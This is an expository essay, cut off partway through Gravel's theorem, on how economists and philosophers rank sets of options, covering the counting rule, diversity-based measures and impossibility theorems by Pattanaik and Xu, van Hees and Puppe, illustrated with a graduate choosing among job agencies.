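# Ranking sets of options: complete orderings, impossibility theorems and measures of empowerment

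## What it means to rank sets of options

Decision theory mostly compares single outcomes, but people often have to choose between sets of options first and pick an option from the chosen set later. A student who chooses a degree, for example, also determines which careers stay open. Since the late 1970s, economists and philosophers have proposed rules for ranking such sets and proved that some attractive conditions on these rules contradict one another. *Ranking Sets of Objects* (Barberà, Bossert and Pattanaik, 2001) surveys the results, which bear on voting, matching students to colleges and measuring freedom. Artificial intelligence researchers have since encountered a similar problem when trying to define how much power an agent has.

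A small example illustrates most of the theory. A graduate could end up in one of four jobs, which she values at a = 10, b = 8, c = 2 and d = 1. Today she has to sign with one of four recruitment agencies, which offer the sets {a}, {a,b}, {b,c,d} and {c,d}. In the spring she will pick a job from her agency's set. The set {a,b} is clearly better than {c,d}. It is harder to say whether {a,b} is better than {a}, since she prefers a to b, or whether the three jobs in {b,c,d}, only one of them good, could make up for losing a.

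### The vocabulary

An option set, also called a menu or opportunity set, is the set of alternatives from which an agent will later choose exactly one. Gustafsson (2019), in *A Paradox for the Intrinsic Value of Freedom of Choice*, allows sets with a single member, which circumstances force on the agent. The graduate therefore has a choice if her option set is {a,b}, but if it is {a}, she gets job a whether she wants it or not.

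An option set lists the options available to a person, but not why others are unavailable. Barberà and colleagues give the example of a person who cannot become a football player, either because of a physical handicap or because the state bars black people from football teams. The option set is the same in both cases, so any ranking of sets has to treat them alike, although the ban arguably takes away more freedom. Most researchers in the formal literature accept this limitation and take the sets as given.

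A ranking of sets is complete if it compares every pair, so a complete ranking must place {a} above, below or level with {b,c,d}. This is a demanding requirement, since even four jobs make 15 non-empty sets and 105 pairs of sets. A ranking is transitive if, whenever A is at least as good as B and B is at least as good as C, A is at least as good as C. If the graduate finds {a,b} at least as good as {a}, and {a} at least as good as {b,c,d}, then under transitivity she must also find {a,b} at least as good as {b,c,d}. A ranking that is both complete and transitive is an ordering. A partial ranking is transitive but leaves some pairs uncompared. The graduate has a partial ranking if she is sure that {a,b} is better than {a} but has no view on how {a} compares with {b,c,d}.

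Three further conditions concern what is inside the sets. Under monotonicity, adding an option never makes a set worse, so {b,c,d} must be at least as good as {c,d}. Under strict monotonicity, adding an option always makes a set better, so {a,b} and {a,d} both rank above {a}, even though d is a job she would hardly consider. Foster (2010), in *Freedom, Opportunity and Wellbeing*, thinks that few people would dispute monotonicity but that the strict version is open to real doubt, because it applies no matter what the new option is like.

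The extension condition requires one-member sets to be ranked in the same order as their members, so {a} comes first, followed by {b}, {c} and {d}. Whether this seemingly obvious condition is appropriate depends on what the ranking is for. Someone who wants to rank sets only by the freedom of choice they offer will reject it, because neither {a} nor {d} offers any. For example, the counting rule, which ranks sets by how many options they contain, ranks all four equally.

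Independence says that adding the same new option to two sets does not change how they compare. For example, if a person prefers {a} to {c,d}, she should also prefer {a,b} to {b,c,d}. The condition comes in several strengths, and a theorem can hold under one version and fail under another. Suppose she prefers {b} to {c}, and then a, which she would choose over either, is added to both sets. She may well rank {a,b} and {a,c} equally. A weak version of independence permits this, because it requires only that the addition not reverse a strict preference or make the sets incomparable. Strict independence forbids it, because a strict preference has to stay strict. Another version also applies in reverse, from the larger sets to the smaller ones, so her tie between {a,b} and {a,c} would imply a tie between {b} and {c}. Foster regards the forward direction as basic to any notion of freedom, but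 the reverse direction as too restrictive for many plausible notions.

### Who picks from the set

All this assumes that the graduate chooses the job. Barberà and colleagues open their survey with an agent who prefers x to y, and give six different rankings of {x}, {y} and {x,y}, each of which makes sense under some interpretation of the sets. The three main interpretations are that the agent chooses one member of the set, gets one by chance, or gets all of them. The simplest rules for these interpretations give very different results when applied to the job offers.

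| Set | She chooses (best member) | Chance chooses, equal odds (average) | All arrive together (sum) |
|---|---|---|---|
| {a} | 10 | 10 | 10 |
| {a,b} | 10 | 9 | 18 |
| {b,c,d} | 8 | 3.67 | 11 |
| {c,d} | 2 | 1.5 | 3 |

If an agency assigns jobs by lot, adding the worse job b to {a} makes the set worse, so monotonicity is the wrong condition to impose. This assumes that each job is equally likely, but much of the theory of choice under uncertainty uses no probabilities. Without them, a pessimist who looks only at the worst case ranks {a,b} equal to {b}, and an optimist who looks only at the best case ranks it equal to {a}.

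The last column fits part-time jobs that she could hold at the same time, or a college that admits a whole group of students. In this column, {b,c,d} moves above {a}. Adding up the values assumes that every member is worth having and that the members do not interfere with each other. If x and y are both unwanted, having both may be worse than having either alone.

Most of what follows concerns sets from which the agent chooses, though an early impossibility theorem comes from the case where chance does.

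### Set inclusion and the best-option rule

The most cautious way to rank option sets is by set inclusion, which counts A as at least as good as B if A contains everything in B. Whatever her tastes turn out to be, the graduate with {a,b} can do everything she could have done with {a}. The only obvious exception, which Foster mentions in a footnote, is that more options can make deciding harder, and this could outweigh the benefit of having them.

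Set inclusion is transitive, but it leaves most pairs unranked. In the example, it puts {a,b} above {a} and {b,c,d} above {c,d}, but doesn't rank the other four pairs. One of those is {a} and {c,d}, even though the job in {a} is worth five times the better job in {c,d}. Over all 15 sets, it ranks 50 of the 105 pairs. With ten jobs the share falls to about 11 per cent, because when two sets are picked at random from a long list, one rarely contains the other. Foster calls this "severe incompleteness" and takes it as a reason to use information about how good the options are.

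The best-option rule, which economists call the indirect-utility criterion, uses only that information. It ranks A at least as high as B exactly when the best member of A is at least as good as the best member of B. In the example, {a} and {a,b} tie at 10, followed by {b,c,d} at 8 and {c,d} at 2. Because the rule compares sets by comparing single options, it is complete and transitive whenever the ranking of the options is. It also satisfies monotonicity, the extension condition and the weak version of independence.

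The best-option rule is equivalent to a precise condition under which inferior options add no value. Barberà and colleagues report a result by the economist David Kreps that an ordering of sets is the best-option rule for some ordering of the options if and only if it satisfies this condition: whenever A is at least as good as B, adding all of B to A leaves A exactly as good as before. The jobs show why the condition implies the rule. Since {b} is at least as good as {c}, the condition makes {b,c} exactly as good as {b}. By transitivity, {b,c} is then at least as good as {d}, so adding d changes nothing, and {b,c,d} is also exactly as good as {b}. The same steps reduce any finite set to its best member. Any ordering that differs from the best-option rule must therefore make at least one set better or worse when a set that is no better is added to it.

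Standard consumer theory uses the best-option rule, usually without stating it. In *Freedom of Choice*, Sen (1987) considers a consumer's budget set, which contains all the bundles of goods she can afford at given prices. If every bundle is removed except the one she would have bought anyway, then under the standard theory she is exactly as well off as before, although she no longer has any choice. Sen thinks this is easy to understand if choice matters only for what it brings, but he asks whether it also matters for other reasons. The graduate's tie between {a} and {a,b} raises the same question.

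### Reasons for keeping b open

She might want b kept open because her preferences could change before the spring. Foster describes a graduate, Jill, who is undecided between teaching and civil engineering. On the traditional view, if Jill's preference were fixed and known, we could predict her choice and the other occupations would add nothing. Because she is unsure, they may add something, and how much depends on how unsure she is. Suppose there is a 20 per cent chance that by spring the graduate choosing between a and b will value b at 10 and a at 8. Then {a} is worth 0.8 × 10 + 0.2 × 8 = 9.6 to her on average, and {a,b} is worth 10.

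An option may also disappear. If there is a 10 per cent chance that the employer withdraws a, while b is safe and having no job counts as 0, then {a} is worth 9 on average and {a,b} is worth 9.8. In *Preference for flexibility and the opportunities of choice*, Barberà and Grodal (2011) model an agent who selects a set without knowing which of its members will remain available, then takes the best one left. Such an agent can prefer a set to one of its subsets even when both contain the same best element, which economists call a preference for flexibility.

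Both of these reasons are consistent with the idea that only the final job matters. They apply the best-option rule to a future that the graduate cannot yet see. If she became certain of her tastes and of the offers, the extra value of b would drop to zero. Sen calls this kind of value instrumental, because freedom is good as a means to something else. He contrasts it with intrinsic value, which freedom would have as an end in itself, even under complete certainty.

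Sen's best-known illustration compares a person who fasts with one who starves. Both go without food, but the first could have eaten, and Sen thinks any sensible account of their lives has to include that difference. One way to do this is to include the available alternatives in the description of what a person does. Taking a from {a,b} then counts as a different achievement from taking a when it is the only option. One could even keep the best-option rule, since the value of the chosen item would already include the value of having had a choice.

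Sen acknowledges that this redescription has a drawback, because it leaves a standard test of consistent choice unable to rule anything out. The test says that someone who picks x from a large set should still pick x from a smaller set that contains it. Sen might read *The Times* when he is free to read any paper or none, but refuse to read it if the government banned all the others. He fails the test if the options are described as economists usually describe them. If *The Times* under a ban counts as a different option from *The Times* freely chosen, he passes, but so would anybody, because the two sets no longer have an option in common.

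Some arguments for valuing choice fall between Sen's two kinds. Barberà and colleagues trace one of them, that choosing develops a person's faculties, to John Stuart Mill. It treats freedom as a means, but to personal development rather than to a better job. It also supports only some additions to a set. Adding a rotten apple to a good one doesn't exercise anyone's judgement, and neither does adding d to {a,b}, so Mill's argument gives no grounds for strict monotonicity. Barberà and colleagues also take a more directly intrinsic argument from Robert Nozick, that people give meaning to their lives by shaping them according to their own plan.

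Gustafsson calls the instrumental value of freedom "fairly uncontroversial" but denies that freedom has intrinsic value, because five conditions that he thinks such value would have to meet cannot all hold. Even if he is right, the graduate might have a change of mind or an offer might be withdrawn, and these possibilities are enough to justify paying something to keep b. His argument would matter more for a graduate who was certain of everything and still preferred {a,b}.

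Each of these reasons can favour {a,b} over {a}, so we cannot tell from the preference alone which one applies. They also do not settle the comparison between {a} and {b,c,d}, since the first set has the better job and the second has more jobs. Can an ordering reward keeping more and better options open, and what must it give up to do so? The same question applies to the measures of power that researchers have proposed for AI agents. Many of these assign a single number to each situation, and any ranking by a single number is complete and transitive.

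## Counting the options: Pattanaik and Xu's theorem

The simplest way to reward a set for offering more options is to count them. Pattanaik and Xu (1990), in *On Ranking Opportunity Sets in Terms of Freedom of Choice*, showed that counting is the only way to rank finite option sets that satisfies three plausible axioms. They wanted to rank sets purely by the freedom of choice they offer, so the graduate's preference for job a over job d doesn't affect the ranking.

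Write A ≽ B if A offers at least as much freedom of choice as B, A ≻ B if it offers more, and A ~ B if the two offer the same amount. In the version that Barberà and colleagues give, the axioms are:

- The no-choice axiom: {x} ~ {y} for all options x and y. A person with only one option has no choice, whatever that option is.
- The expansion axiom: {x,y} ≻ {x} whenever x and y are different. Two options give her some choice and one gives her none.
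- The independence axiom: if x is in neither A nor B, then A ≽ B if and only if A ∪ {x} ≽ B ∪ {x}, where A ∪ {x} is the set A with x added.

The expansion axiom is much weaker than strict monotonicity, because it covers only the step from one option to two. The independence axiom is the strong, if-and-only-if version, so it preserves strict comparisons.

According to the theorem, a transitive relation satisfies all three axioms if and only if it is the counting rule, under which A ≽ B exactly when A has at least as many members as B. It follows from the axioms that the ranking compares every pair of sets, so Pattanaik and Xu did not need to assume this.

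### Why the axioms lead to counting

The counting rule satisfies the axioms because all one-member sets have the same count, two is more than one, and adding the same new option to two sets raises both counts by one. It is harder to show that no other transitive ranking satisfies them. The proof shows that sets of equal size must tie, and then that a larger set must rank above a smaller one.

The proof that sets of equal size tie is by induction. One-member sets tie by the no-choice axiom. Now suppose that all sets with n members tie, and take two sets A and B with n + 1 members each. If A and B share an option, removing it from both leaves two sets with n members. These tie, and by independence they still tie when the shared option is put back. If A and B share nothing, replacing one member of B with a member of A gives a set with n + 1 members that shares at least one option with each.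 This set therefore ties with both, and by transitivity A ties with B.

This is why {a,b} ties with {c,d} in the jobs example. Since {b} ~ {c}, adding a to both gives {a,b} ~ {a,c}. Since {a} ~ {d}, adding c to both gives {a,c} ~ {c,d}. By transitivity, {a,b} ~ {c,d}.

Now suppose that A has more members than B. Let F be a subset of A that is the same size as B, so that F ~ B. Let f be an option in F, and let g be an option that is in A but not in F. By the expansion axiom, {f,g} ≻ {f}. If we add the other members of F to both sides, one at a time, independence gives F ∪ {g} ≻ F. In the same way, adding each remaining member of A makes the set strictly better, so A ≻ F ~ B. In the example, {c,d} ≻ {c}, so adding b gives {b,c,d} ≻ {b,c}. Since {b,c} ~ {a,b}, it follows that {b,c,d} ≻ {a,b}.

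In *Freedom of choice*, Klemisch-Ahlert (1993) drops the no-choice axiom, gives each option a positive weight and ranks sets by their total weight. Every such rule satisfies the expansion and independence axioms, but it matches the counting rule only if all the weights are equal. These rules all agree only when one set contains the other. Expansion and independence therefore settle only the 50 nested pairs of job sets, and the other 55 pairs depend on the no-choice axiom.

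### More jobs but not better ones

The counting rule puts {b,c,d} first with three jobs, followed by {a,b} and {c,d}, which tie with two, and {a} comes last. The ranking is complete and places larger sets higher, but it ignores how good the options are. The agency with the two worst jobs therefore ranks level with the agency with the two best, and above the agency that offers only the best job. Over all 15 sets, the rule has only four levels, and 27 of the 105 pairs tie.

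This insensitivity to quality comes from the no-choice axiom, which ties all one-option sets. The axiom contradicts the extension condition whenever the agent prefers one option to another. The induction extends these ties to larger sets, so swapping a good job for a bad one never changes a set's rank.

Some other measures produce the same ranking. The philosopher Hillel Steiner takes a fixed list of actions and divides the number a person is free to perform by the total, so {a,b} would score 2/4 on a list of four actions. In simple cases, a measure of empowerment for machines equals the logarithm of the count, which also leaves the order unchanged.

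Counting stops being useful when sets are infinite, as a consumer's budget set usually is. Pattanaik and Xu later proposed four properties for ranking infinite sets of points in space, and Barberà and colleagues note that ranking such sets by volume satisfies all four.

### A kind of impossibility theorem

Pattanaik and Xu saw their theorem as a problem for the counting rule, although deriving a rule from plausible axioms would normally count in its favour. In their abstract, they call counting a "naive principle", and van Hees (2004), in *Freedom of choice and diversity of options*, reports that they thought of the result as a sort of impossibility theorem. If counting is too naive to be right, at least one of the three axioms must be rejected, because no transitive ranking can satisfy all three together with a further condition that the counting rule violates.

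They gave an example about ways of travelling. The no-choice axiom implies {train} ~ {blue car}. Adding a red car to both sets then gives {train, red car} ~ {blue car, red car}, by independence. Yet a train and a car seem to offer more choice than two cars that differ only in colour. The argument doesn't use the expansion axiom, so anyone who rejects the conclusion has to reject the no-choice axiom or independence.

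Pattanaik and Xu blamed independence, because it ignores how similar the new option is to those already in the set. *Similarity of Options and the Measurement of Diversity* (Bossert, Pattanaik and Xu, 2002) gives a political example. A new left-wing party adds a lot to the range of views on offer in an election with four right-wing parties and one centrist party, but it would add very little if the four were left-wing parties with nearly the same platform as its own.

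Sen instead blames the no-choice axiom. In an example that Barberà and colleagues quote, he compares being allowed only to hop home from the office on one leg with being allowed only to walk. The no-choice axiom makes him equally free in both cases, which he finds absurd, since he would choose to walk. He objects to the expansion axiom for a similar reason, because someone who can already walk home gains little from permission to hop. Klemisch-Ahlert gives a case in which one option means being well fed with full civil liberties and the other means starvation and severe restrictions. The same objection applies to larger sets, since a choice between c and d does not seem worth as much as a choice between a and b.

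One reply, which Van Hees defends, is that preferences matter to the value of the freedom a set offers but are not needed to say how much freedom it offers. On this view, {a} and {d} offer equally little freedom, even though one is worth far more to the graduate. I think this is a reasonable defence of the no-choice axiom. But if the counting rule measures only the amount of freedom, she can no longer use it to decide which agency to sign with, and would need a rule that also uses her preferences.

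The same reply does not answer the objection about the two cars, because that objection is about the amount of freedom. Even someone who likes cars and trains equally seems to have less choice between two cars than between a car and a train. However, van Hees mentions that the philosopher Ian Carter denies that the diversity of a person's options affects how free she is.

### Taking similarity into account

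Pattanaik and Xu proposed a fix in *On diversity and freedom of choice* (2000). They assume that any two options are either similar or dissimilar. Their rule divides each set into the fewest possible groups whose members are all similar to one another, then ranks sets by the number of groups. The two cars form one group, while the train and the red car form two. The rule violates independence and also the expansion axiom, because adding a second car to the first does not increase the count. It satisfies the no-choice axiom, one of the three conditions from which Lahiri (2001) derives the rule in *On Diversity and Freedom of Choice*.

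Similarity need not be transitive. A minibus might count as similar to a car and to a coach, although a car and a coach are dissimilar. The sets {car, coach} and {car, minibus, coach} then both need two groups, so they tie. A bigger problem is that the rule ignores degrees of similarity. Van Hees points out that a blue train and a red bus make two groups, as do a blue train and a glass of red wine. If no two options are similar, the rule is the same as the counting rule.

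Klemisch-Ahlert instead measures the range of the options. She treats options as points in space and looks at a set's convex hull, the smallest convex shape that contains all its points. A ranks at least as high as B if we can fit B's hull inside A's by shifting or reflecting it. On a single scale, the hull is the segment between the two most extreme options. If the blue car is at 0, the red car at 1 and the train at 10, the two cars span 1, while the red car and the train span 9.

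Since we can shift any single point onto any other, one-option sets still tie, and a second option always increases the range. But Klemisch-Ahlert keeps independence only for pairs of sets where one hull already contains the other. Her ranking is also incomplete when there are several dimensions. If one set of trips varies only in price and another only in speed, neither hull can be shifted to fit inside the other, and she doesn't allow rotations. She thinks different dimensions may matter differently to freedom, so there is no general way to weigh price against speed.

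Range also has an odd implication for free speech. If opinions lie on a line from left to right, a country that permits only the two most extreme opinions has the same range as a country that permits every opinion. Klemisch-Ahlert accepts this because she thinks this freedom depends mainly on the extremes. Van Hees finds it odd, and adds that many Western countries, which permit everything except the extreme right, would count as less free than a country that permitted only the two extremes.

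Klemisch-Ahlert responds to such conflicts by combining range with counting. One version ranks A above B only if both criteria allow it, which leaves more pairs uncompared. The others give one criterion priority and use the second to break ties. All of them rank the train and the red car above the two cars, since both sets have two members and the first has the greater range. But putting counting first ranks three nearly identical cars above a train and a car, and putting range first ranks the two extreme opinions above any number of opinions that span slightly less.

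A rule that needs less information comes from Bervoets and Gravel (2006), in *Appraising Diversity with an Ordinal Notion of Similarity*. They think biologists would agree that a chimpanzee and a bee differ more than a trout and a salmon, but not that they differ exactly twice as much. So they use only the order in which pairs differ, and rank each set by its two most dissimilar members. They derive this rule from three conditions:

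- Two-option sets follow the order of dissimilarity between their members, and one-option sets all tie.
- Adding options never makes a set less diverse.
- If A is at least as diverse as B ∪ C, B ∪ D and C ∪ D, it is at least as diverse as B ∪ C ∪ D, and the same holds with "more diverse" throughout.

Completeness again follows from the conditions together with transitivity. The rule satisfies the no-choice and expansion axioms but not independence, and it ranks the train and the red car above the two cars. However, it depends only on the most dissimilar pair in each set. In an example with four ways of travelling, Bervoets and Gravel assume that going on foot and taking a train differ the most. The set {foot, train} then ties with the set of all four and ranks above {bike, car, train}. They consider breaking ties with the next most dissimilar pairs, which would put the full set above {foot,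 train} but leave {foot, train} above {bike, car, train}.

The last of their three conditions prevents smaller differences from adding up. They give an example in which w and z are 7 apart, w and y are 5 apart, and x is 3 from both w and y. The pair {w,z} is more diverse than any pair drawn from w, x and y. If we added up distances, though, {w,x,y} would score 11 and rank above {w,z}.

The economists Klaus Nehring and Clemens Puppe (2002) allow contributions to add up. As Bervoets and Gravel describe their approach, each attribute has a value, and a set's score is the total value of the attributes its members have, counting each attribute once. Suppose being a car is worth 4, being blue or red is worth 1 each, and being a train is worth 5. The blue car, the red car and the train then each score 5 on their own. Adding the red car to the blue car gives 6, because they share the attribute of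 being a car, while adding it to the train gives 10, which violates independence. Weights that gave one-option sets different scores would violate the no-choice axiom too. The approach also needs numerical weights, and it is not obvious where these should come from.

| Rule | {blue car} | {blue car, red car} | {train, red car} | All three | Axioms given up |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Counting | 1 | 2 | 2 | 3 | None |
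| Similarity groups | 1 | 1 | 2 | 2 | Independence, expansion |
| Range, or most dissimilar pair | 0 | 1 | 9 | 10 | Independence |
| Attributes | 5 | 6 | 10 | 11 | Independence; no-choice for most weights |

### Van Hees's difficulties

One could try to adjust independence for similarity instead of dropping it, but van Hees found that the most natural versions of this approach lead to contradictions. He assumes a numerical distance between any two options and extends it to a distance between an option and a set. His condition of restricted independence applies when we add x to both A and B. If A ~ B, the set that was further from x becomes better, and the sets stay tied if the distances are equal. If A ≻ B and x is at least as far from A as from B, then A stays strictly better.

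Suppose we measure the distance from x to a set by its nearest member. Van Hees mentions holidays in Greece that last one, two, three or four weeks, and these are enough for a contradiction:

1. By the no-choice axiom, {1} ~ {4}.
2. Add the three-week holiday to both. It is two weeks away from 1 but only one week away from 4, so {1,3} ≻ {3,4}.
3. Add the two-week holiday. Its nearest neighbour is one week away in both sets, so {1,2,3} ≻ {2,3,4}.
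4. Now start again from {1} ~ {4}, but add the two-week holiday first. This gives {2,4} ≻ {1,2}, and adding the three-week holiday then gives {2,3,4} ≻ {1,2,3}.

The argument does not use transitivity or completeness, so it applies even to partial rankings. It works for any four evenly spaced options, where the distance between two options is the sum of the steps between them.

Van Hees obtains similar results for other distances and for two related conditions. Under weak restricted composition, adding x to a set gives a better set than adding y if x is further from the original set, and an equally good one if x and y are equally far from it. Restricted composition extends restricted independence to cases where we add one option to A and a different one to B.

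| Distance from an option to a set | Conditions that conflict | Options needed |
|---|---|---|
| Nearest member | No-choice axiom and restricted independence | Four evenly spaced |
| Nearest member | Transitivity and weak restricted composition | Four evenly spaced |
| Furthest member | No-choice axiom and restricted independence | Four evenly spaced |
| Weighted average of nearest and furthest | No-choice axiom and restricted composition | Five evenly spaced |

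All these distances depend on only one or two members of the set. The contradictions disappear if we instead use the sum of the distances to every member. Ranking sets by the total distance between their members satisfies all of these conditions, along with the no-choice axiom and strict monotonicity. But it handles near-duplicates badly, because it can count a second car as adding more freedom than a bicycle. On the travel scale, the red car and the train are 9 apart. Adding a bicycle halfway between them, at 5.5, raises the total to 18, while adding the blue car at 0 raises it to 20.

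To rule this out, van Hees adds a condition he calls insensitivity to small differences, which fixes a small distance and a larger one. If x is within the small distance of some member of A, and y is at least the larger distance from every member, then adding y must be at least as good as adding x. With thresholds of 1 and 4.5, adding the bicycle must be at least as good as adding the blue car. Weak restricted composition requires the opposite, because the blue car's distances to the red car and the train sum to 11 and the bicycle's sum to 9. Using the average instead of the sum makes no difference. In general, the conflict needs three evenly spaced options, at least the larger distance apart, and a fourth just beyond one end that nearly duplicates the option there.

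One might hope to fix this by giving extra weight to the nearest member. Let the distance be c times the distance to the nearest member plus c′ times the sum, with both weights positive. Take a row of 2j − 1 options spaced m apart, and a near-duplicate at distance h beyond one end. The same two conditions conflict whenever

c′[(j − 1)(j − 2)m + 2(j − 1)h] > c(m − h).

The left side grows roughly as the square of j, so a long enough row always produces the contradiction, however much weight the nearest member gets. Such rows exist whenever the options fill an ordinary space of any dimension.

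Van Hees does not conclude that diversity-based rankings are impossible. He points to a measure by Bossert, Pattanaik and Xu, equivalent to one Martin Weitzman proposed in 1992, that uses the distance to the nearest member of a set. It satisfies both the no-choice axiom and strict monotonicity, and it avoids the contradictions because its independence condition is weaker than van Hees's. He also mentions Nehring and Puppe's attributes as a promising alternative.

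The holiday example suggests that a weaker condition is reasonable. The sets {1,2,3} and {2,3,4} both contain three consecutive lengths, so it seems natural for them to tie. But {1,3} ranks above {3,4}, and restricted independence forbids that advantage from disappearing when we add the two-week holiday to both sets. I therefore think van Hees's results are stronger evidence against his versions of independence than against ranking sets by diversity.

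Even with a perfect measure of diversity, the graduate would not know which jobs are good. If the measure satisfies the no-choice axiom, {a} and {d} tie, and two very different bad jobs can rank above two similar good ones. Fayard, Pirlot and Tsoukiàs (2025), in *On compromising freedom of choice and subjective value*, try to address this by accounting for how much diversity the person wants.

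## Rewarding both more options and better ones

Orderings that reward a set for having both more options and better ones are easy to construct when the number of possible options is finite. Two such orderings combine the best-option rule with the counting rule. The best-first rule ranks sets by their best option and counts options only to break ties. The number-first rule ranks sets by how many options they contain and uses the best option only to break ties. In *Freedom Counts*, Ferreira, Hanaki and colleagues (2023) credit these combinations to a 1994 paper by Bossert, Pattanaik and Xu.

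The sum rule ranks sets by their total weight, like Klemisch-Ahlert's weighted version of counting, and gives better options higher weights. The economists Nicolas Gravel, Jean-François Laslier and Alain Trannoy have also studied sums of positive weights. With the graduate's values as weights, the three rules order her agencies as follows:

| Rule | First | Second | Third | Fourth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
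| Best-first | {a,b} | {a} | {b,c,d} | {c,d} |
| Number-first | {b,c,d} | {a,b} | {c,d} | {a} |
| Sum | {a,b} (18) | {b,c,d} (11) | {a} (10) | {c,d} (3) |

All three rules are complete and transitive. They also satisfy strict monotonicity and the extension condition, so adding a job always improves the set, and a good job on its own ranks above a bad one on its own. But they rank {a} differently (second, last or third), and each rule has consequences that are hard to accept.

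### The price of each rule

Under the best-first rule, the set with the better best option ranks higher, however small the difference and however many options the other set has. If one agency offers a single job worth 10.01 and another offers a hundred different jobs worth 10 each, the rule ranks the first agency's set higher.

The best-first rule also violates independence. It ranks {a} above {b,c,d}, because a is worth 10 and the best job in {b,c,d} is worth only 8. If both agencies add a new job e, worth 12, then e is the best job in both sets. The rule then compares the number of jobs, and ranks {b,c,d,e} above {a,e} because it has four jobs rather than two. Adding e has reversed a strict preference, which even the weak version of independence forbids.

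The number-first rule satisfies the weak version. It ranks {a,d} above {b,c}, and adding e to both sets makes them tie but doesn't reverse the order. However, the rule always ranks two bad offers above one excellent offer, so it ranks {c,d} above {a} however much a is worth.

The sum rule satisfies even strict independence, because a new option adds the same weight to both sets. However, enough poor offers outweigh an excellent one. Eleven jobs worth 1 each score 11, more than {a}.

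The sum rule also depends heavily on the choice of weights. If we add 10 to the value of every job, the differences between the jobs stay the same, but {b,c,d} now scores 41, {a,b} 38, {c,d} 23 and {a} 20, which is the number-first order. If the weights are instead 1,000, 100, 10 and 1, the sum rule gives the best-first order. Economists usually treat two utility scales that differ only by a constant as equivalent, so the graduate can't get the weights from an ordinary utility scale and has to decide how many poor jobs would make up for a good one.

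*Freedom of choice and rational decisions* (Puppe 1995) describes a refinement of the best-first rule that avoids the reversal. It compares the best options, then the second-best if those tie, and so on. If one set runs out first, the larger set ranks higher. When both agencies add e, the best jobs tie at 12, but the next-best are worth 10 and 8, so {a,e} stays ahead. The rule still ranks the job worth 10.01 above the hundred jobs worth 10.

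Someone who dislikes all these consequences could give up completeness. Ferreira and colleagues describe a rule, also from the 1994 paper, that ranks two sets only if the best-option rule and the counting rule agree. It leaves {a} and {b,c,d} unranked, so it doesn't help the graduate with her hardest choice.

### Puppe's theorem

With finitely many options, then, strict monotonicity, the extension condition and strict independence are compatible in a complete ordering. A conflict appears when options can vary continuously. Puppe considers options that differ in at least two respects, such as the salary and commuting time of a job, and imposes four conditions on a transitive ranking of finite sets:

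- The extension condition, as before.
- Preference-basedness: if x is at least as good as y, replacing y with x never makes a set worse.
- Minimal preference for freedom: every set with two or more options is strictly better than at least one smaller, non-empty set drawn from it.
- Continuity: very small changes to the options in a set do not suddenly change how it compares with other sets.

Minimal preference for freedom is a weak condition. Even the best-option rule satisfies it for jobs of different value, since {a,b} is better than {b}. The condition adds something only when two options x and y are equally good, in which case {x,y} must be better than either option alone.

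Continuity can be defined in two ways. In one, a weak comparison that holds for every set in a converging sequence also holds in the limit. In the other, a strict comparison still holds after any sufficiently small change. Puppe proves that if the person can compare every pair of options, no ranking satisfies the first three conditions together with either version of continuity. This is true even if the ranking of sets is allowed to be incomplete.

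The proof uses two options that become ever more alike. Suppose the graduate needs an extra £100 a year to make up for each extra minute of commuting. Job x pays £40,000 with a 30-minute commute and job y pays £41,000 with a 40-minute commute, so she likes them equally.

1. By minimal preference for freedom, {x,y} is strictly better than {x}.
2. Replace y with a job that pays £40,100 and has a 31-minute commute. She likes this job exactly as much as y, so by preference-basedness the new pair is exactly as good as {x,y}.
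3. Continue with a job that pays £40,010 and has a commute of 30 minutes and 6 seconds, and so on. Each new pair is still exactly as good as {x,y}.
4. In the limit the second job is identical to x, and the pair becomes {x}, which is strictly worse. The advantage of having a second job therefore disappears all at once, which violates continuity.

A series like this exists for any complete and continuous preference in two or more dimensions. If the person likes some options more than others, infinitely many separate paths lead from a better option to a worse one, and each path crosses every level of value in between. Infinitely many options are therefore equally good, and within a bounded region some of them must lie arbitrarily close together. In one dimension, such a series may not exist. For example, if jobs differ only in salary and more is always better, no two jobs are equally good, and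 the best-option rule satisfies all four conditions.

The best-first, number-first and sum rules satisfy the first three conditions, so they all violate continuity. If jobs x and y are worth 10 each, the sum rule scores the pair at 20 however similar they become, but at 10 once they are identical. This matters in practice even if the graduate has only a few jobs to choose from, because an agency could double its score by listing the same job twice with start dates a day apart.

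### Which condition to give up

Preference-basedness is the most doubtful condition, because it ignores how similar the options are. If someone likes a blue car at least as much as a train, the condition requires {blue car, red car} to be at least as good as {train, red car}. Puppe discusses this example and replies that variety seems valuable mainly because future preferences are uncertain, and his model contains no uncertainty. That reply is weak against someone who values freedom intrinsically, because they may value variety intrinsically too.

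A complete and continuous ordering can reward both quality and freedom if it need not satisfy preference-basedness. In Puppe's example, the options are points in a plane, and a set's score is the value of its best option, plus the greatest distance between any two of its options, plus the area of its convex hull. Suppose x, y and z are worth 10, 8 and 5, and x is 1 away from y but 4 away from z. Then {x,y} scores 11 and {x,z} scores 14, although y is better than z. A second option very close to the first adds almost nothing, so the score doesn't jump when it is added. To use such a score, someone must decide how much distance is worth in units of value.

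Puppe himself puts more weight on the assumption that the person can compare all options. Someone who knows exactly what she wants, and will still want it later, has little reason to keep her options open, but someone with vague preferences might gain from delaying the decision.

He shows that the preferences need only be slightly incomplete. Suppose the graduate prefers one job to another only if it is worth at least 3 more, and otherwise cannot compare them. To compare sets A and B, Puppe's rule combines them and finds the options that no other option beats. A is at least as good as B if A contains all of these options. Neither a nor b beats the other, so {a,b} ranks above {a}. Adding c to {a,b} makes no difference, because a and b both beat it. The rule leaves {a} and {b,c,d} unranked, because the unbeaten jobs are a and b and each set contains only one of them.

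This ranking satisfies the first three conditions and the version of continuity for weak comparisons. The earlier proof fails because the graduate can no longer compare y with the job that replaces it, so preference-basedness does not imply that the two pairs are equally good.

Puppe also proves a stronger theorem that applies to incomplete preferences. It adds monotonicity, requires both versions of continuity, and changes preference-basedness so that replacing y with x can make a set strictly worse only if the set contains an option that the person prefers to x but not to y. No ranking meets all these requirements.

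He does not treat this as a proper impossibility result, because he finds the conditions less compelling. Requiring both versions of continuity is especially demanding. David Schmeidler proved that the two together imply completeness under fairly mild additional assumptions, so they largely rule out the incompleteness that the stronger theorem was supposed to allow.

### Gravel's theorem

Another way to reward both freedom and quality, as Sen suggested, is to start with a criterion of freedom and supplement it with preferences. Gravel showed in *Ranking Opportunity Sets on the Basis of their Freedom of Choice* that the resulting ranking is transitive only in special cases.

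The jobs illustrate the difficulty. Suppose that a set offers more freedom than any smaller set it contains, and that the graduate uses the best-option rule whenever neither set contains the other. Then:

1. {a,b,c} ≻ {a,b}, because {a,b,c} contains everything in {a,b} and also c.
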